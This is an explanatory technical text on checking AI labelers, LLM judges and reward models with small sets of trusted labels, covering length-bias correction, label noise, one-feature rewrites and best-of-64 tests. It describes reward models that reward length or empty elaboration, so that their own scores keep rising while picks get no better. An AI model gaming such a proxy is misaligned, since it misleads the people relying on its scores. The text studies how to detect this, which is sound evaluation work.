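Choosing from a list of candidates takes far fewer checked labels than learning from scratch, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Under a standard bound, 219 checked pairs are enough to measure the accuracy of two students to within 10 points with 95% confidence, and 415 are enough for 100 students. The owner could train students with different methods and assumptions, then use the checked pairs to pick one. However, this works only if the list contains a good candidate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable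 Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so the final choice was also inaccurate.

Correcting a suspected length bias is a case with just two candidates, the corrected scores and the original ones. A common correction adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ(A) − θ(B) + c[x(A) − x(B)]),

where θ is quality, x is length and c is the judge's length bias. But adding δx to every response's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons alone can't identify the bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about c.

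The correction therefore assumes that length and quality are unrelated. On SummEval, a set of summaries where longer ones tend to be better, it lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. Xu and colleagues suggest applying the correction only if it agrees with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the original scores do. With 10 or more trusted comparisons, this rule never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but with 40 it allowed only 59% of helpful ones.

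### Choosing between labelers

As Li and Cai proved, neither accuracy nor unlabeled data can generally show which of several AI labelers will train the best student.

Their example has two worlds with the same inputs and the same predictions from two labelers, but different true answers. In the first world, the first labeler has a squared error of 3.25 and its student does worse, at 4.25. In the second, the labeler's error is 11.25 and its student does better, at 8.25. The second labeler's results are the same with the worlds swapped. The best mixture gives the first labeler a weight of 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second. The unlabeled data and the trained students' predictions are the same in both worlds, so any method without clean labels must do badly in at least one.

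Fortunately, the missing information is small. To choose weights for m labelers with n clean labels, the expected extra error is at most about

(m − 1)v / n,

where v bounds the average squared size of the clean labels. With three labelers, 200 clean labels and answers coded as 1 and −1, this is 0.01. The cost depends on the number of labelers and not on the size of the student's representation, since the owner is only choosing among students that the AI labels have already trained.

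Clean labels can also test whether each labeler's student improves on the labeler. In simulations, Li and Cai needed 100–110 clean labels to answer this with 90% reliability when the labelers were near duplicates, no matter how many labelers there were. When the questions about each labeler were independent, the number rose from 175 for two labelers to 749 for 256 labelers.

These figures are only a rough guide for reward models. The theory covers linear students with squared-error loss, and all the experiments use synthetic data. A random sample can also miss rare cases. If one kind of pair makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 200 pairs has a 13% chance of including none of that kind.

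### Testing on held-out trusted pairs

The owner could use 100 of the trusted pairs for debiasing and the other 100 for testing. At 80% accuracy, the test result would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The owner could also train two students, each debiased with one half and tested on the other. This uses every trusted pair for testing, but it requires twice as much training and evaluates the training method more than either student.

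The test should report accuracy separately for each side of a suspected bias, as the audit did for the labeler. The table shows the expected results for students that follow only quality or only length.

| World | Student follows | Accuracy on held-out AI labels | Accuracy on trusted pairs | Trusted pairs where the shorter answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Quality | 80% | 100% | 100% |
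| A | Length | 68% | 80% | 0% |
| B | Quality | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| B | Length | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| C | Quality | 80% | 80% | no such pairs |
| C | Length | 100% | 100% | no such pairs |

Very few pairs are enough to identify the length rule from the last column. A test set of 100 pairs would have about 20 where the shorter answer is better, and a student that gets none of them right has clearly failed. Smaller differences are harder to detect, since an accuracy of 80% on 20 pairs has a margin of error of about 18 points.

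Held-out AI labels are much cheaper, and some work on noisy labels recommends them. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) argues that accuracy on held-out noisy labels reliably predicts accuracy on clean ones, so training can stop when the noisy accuracy starts to fall. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) makes a similar case for choosing training settings with a small noisy validation set. Both are right about World A. With uniform noise,

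accuracy on noisy labels = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × true accuracy,

so the student with the higher noisy accuracy is also the better one.

In World B, the same practice favors students that copy the labeler. If a student learns quality first and length later, its accuracy on the AI labels rises from 80% to 100% while its true accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. Early stopping never triggers, and a search over settings selects those whose students follow the length rule most closely. The owner should therefore tune on trusted labels, or at least check the final choice on them.

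Trusted pairs lose their value as a test if the owner tunes on them too often. If 20 students each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent mistakes, the best of them would score about 87% on the same 100 pairs by luck, so the owner needs a separate set of pairs for the final test.

### Changing one feature at a time

Pairs that differ mainly in one feature, like those that Bharadwaj and colleagues built, can test both judges and trained reward models. The right benchmark is the human preference rate. If people choose the longer version 60% of the time, a good reward model should choose it about as often, and a rate of 50% would be too low.

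*DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a reward model depends on surface features within a normal preference pair. It rewrites the chosen response to remove features such as formatting or wordiness while keeping the content, and leaves the rejected response unchanged. It records how much the score gap between the two responses changes and whether the preference reverses. If the chosen response led by 1.2 points and its condensed version trails by 0.3, the gap changes by 1.5 and the preference reverses. When no valid rewrite exists, the method sets the sensitivity to zero. The owner should count those pairs separately, because untested pairs would otherwise look robust.

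The result of a bias test depends on how the answers are rewritten. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini always preferred an answer with authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration to a short answer with the same content. Yet it penalized answers padded with obvious filler. An owner who tested only with filler would conclude that this judge has no bias toward longer answers.

Each feature needs its own test because a reward model may pass one test and fail another. Zhou and colleagues tested 12 biases and found that even a strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, was highly susceptible to several. In World B, a student that follows length would prefer the longer version of every answer, even when both contain the same facts. The owner could detect this with a few dozen rewritten answers, and would need people's judgments only to decide how much of that preference is legitimate.

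### When accuracy hides the damage

A reward model can keep most of its accuracy while its scores become much less useful. In Wenbin Wu's experiments for *Aligning to Illusions*, swapping 20% of the training labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on pairs with the original labels by only 2.5 points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. But the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses halved with only 16% of the labels swapped. For the larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the gap halved at 33%.

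Under uniform noise, small gaps should shrink in proportion to 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the fraction of labels swapped, so the gaps should halve when a quarter of the labels are swapped. In theory, this doesn't change the order of the responses, but with limited data it makes the model more likely to get the order wrong. With 30% of labels swapped, about 20% of DeBERTa's preferences differed from those of the model trained on the original labels.

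Reliance on length also grew, but the rise from 0.16 to 0.39 mentioned earlier compares an ordinary correlation with a rank correlation. The ordinary correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped, then fell to 0.15 with half swapped, when the scores were almost flat.

Equally accurate sets of labels had different effects depending on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, 40% of DeBERTa's preferences changed. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps changed 23%. Errors on close pairs may therefore do more harm than label accuracy suggests, at least when the labeler is wrong on all of them.

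A shrinking gap is a useful warning of random errors but not of systematic ones. In World B, a student that judges by length agrees with every label, so its gaps keep growing. The owner should therefore consider the gaps alongside accuracy on the trusted pairs and the results of the tests that change one feature.

The final test should cover the responses that the reward model will favor in use. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The picks improved less as the share of swapped labels grew, and with half the labels swapped, they were no better than random responses on this measure. Yet every reward model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses.

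An owner can run the same test by asking people to compare each pick with a random response to the same prompt. In World B, a student that follows length would always pick the longest of the 64 responses, and the owner could see that before anyone judged the picks.
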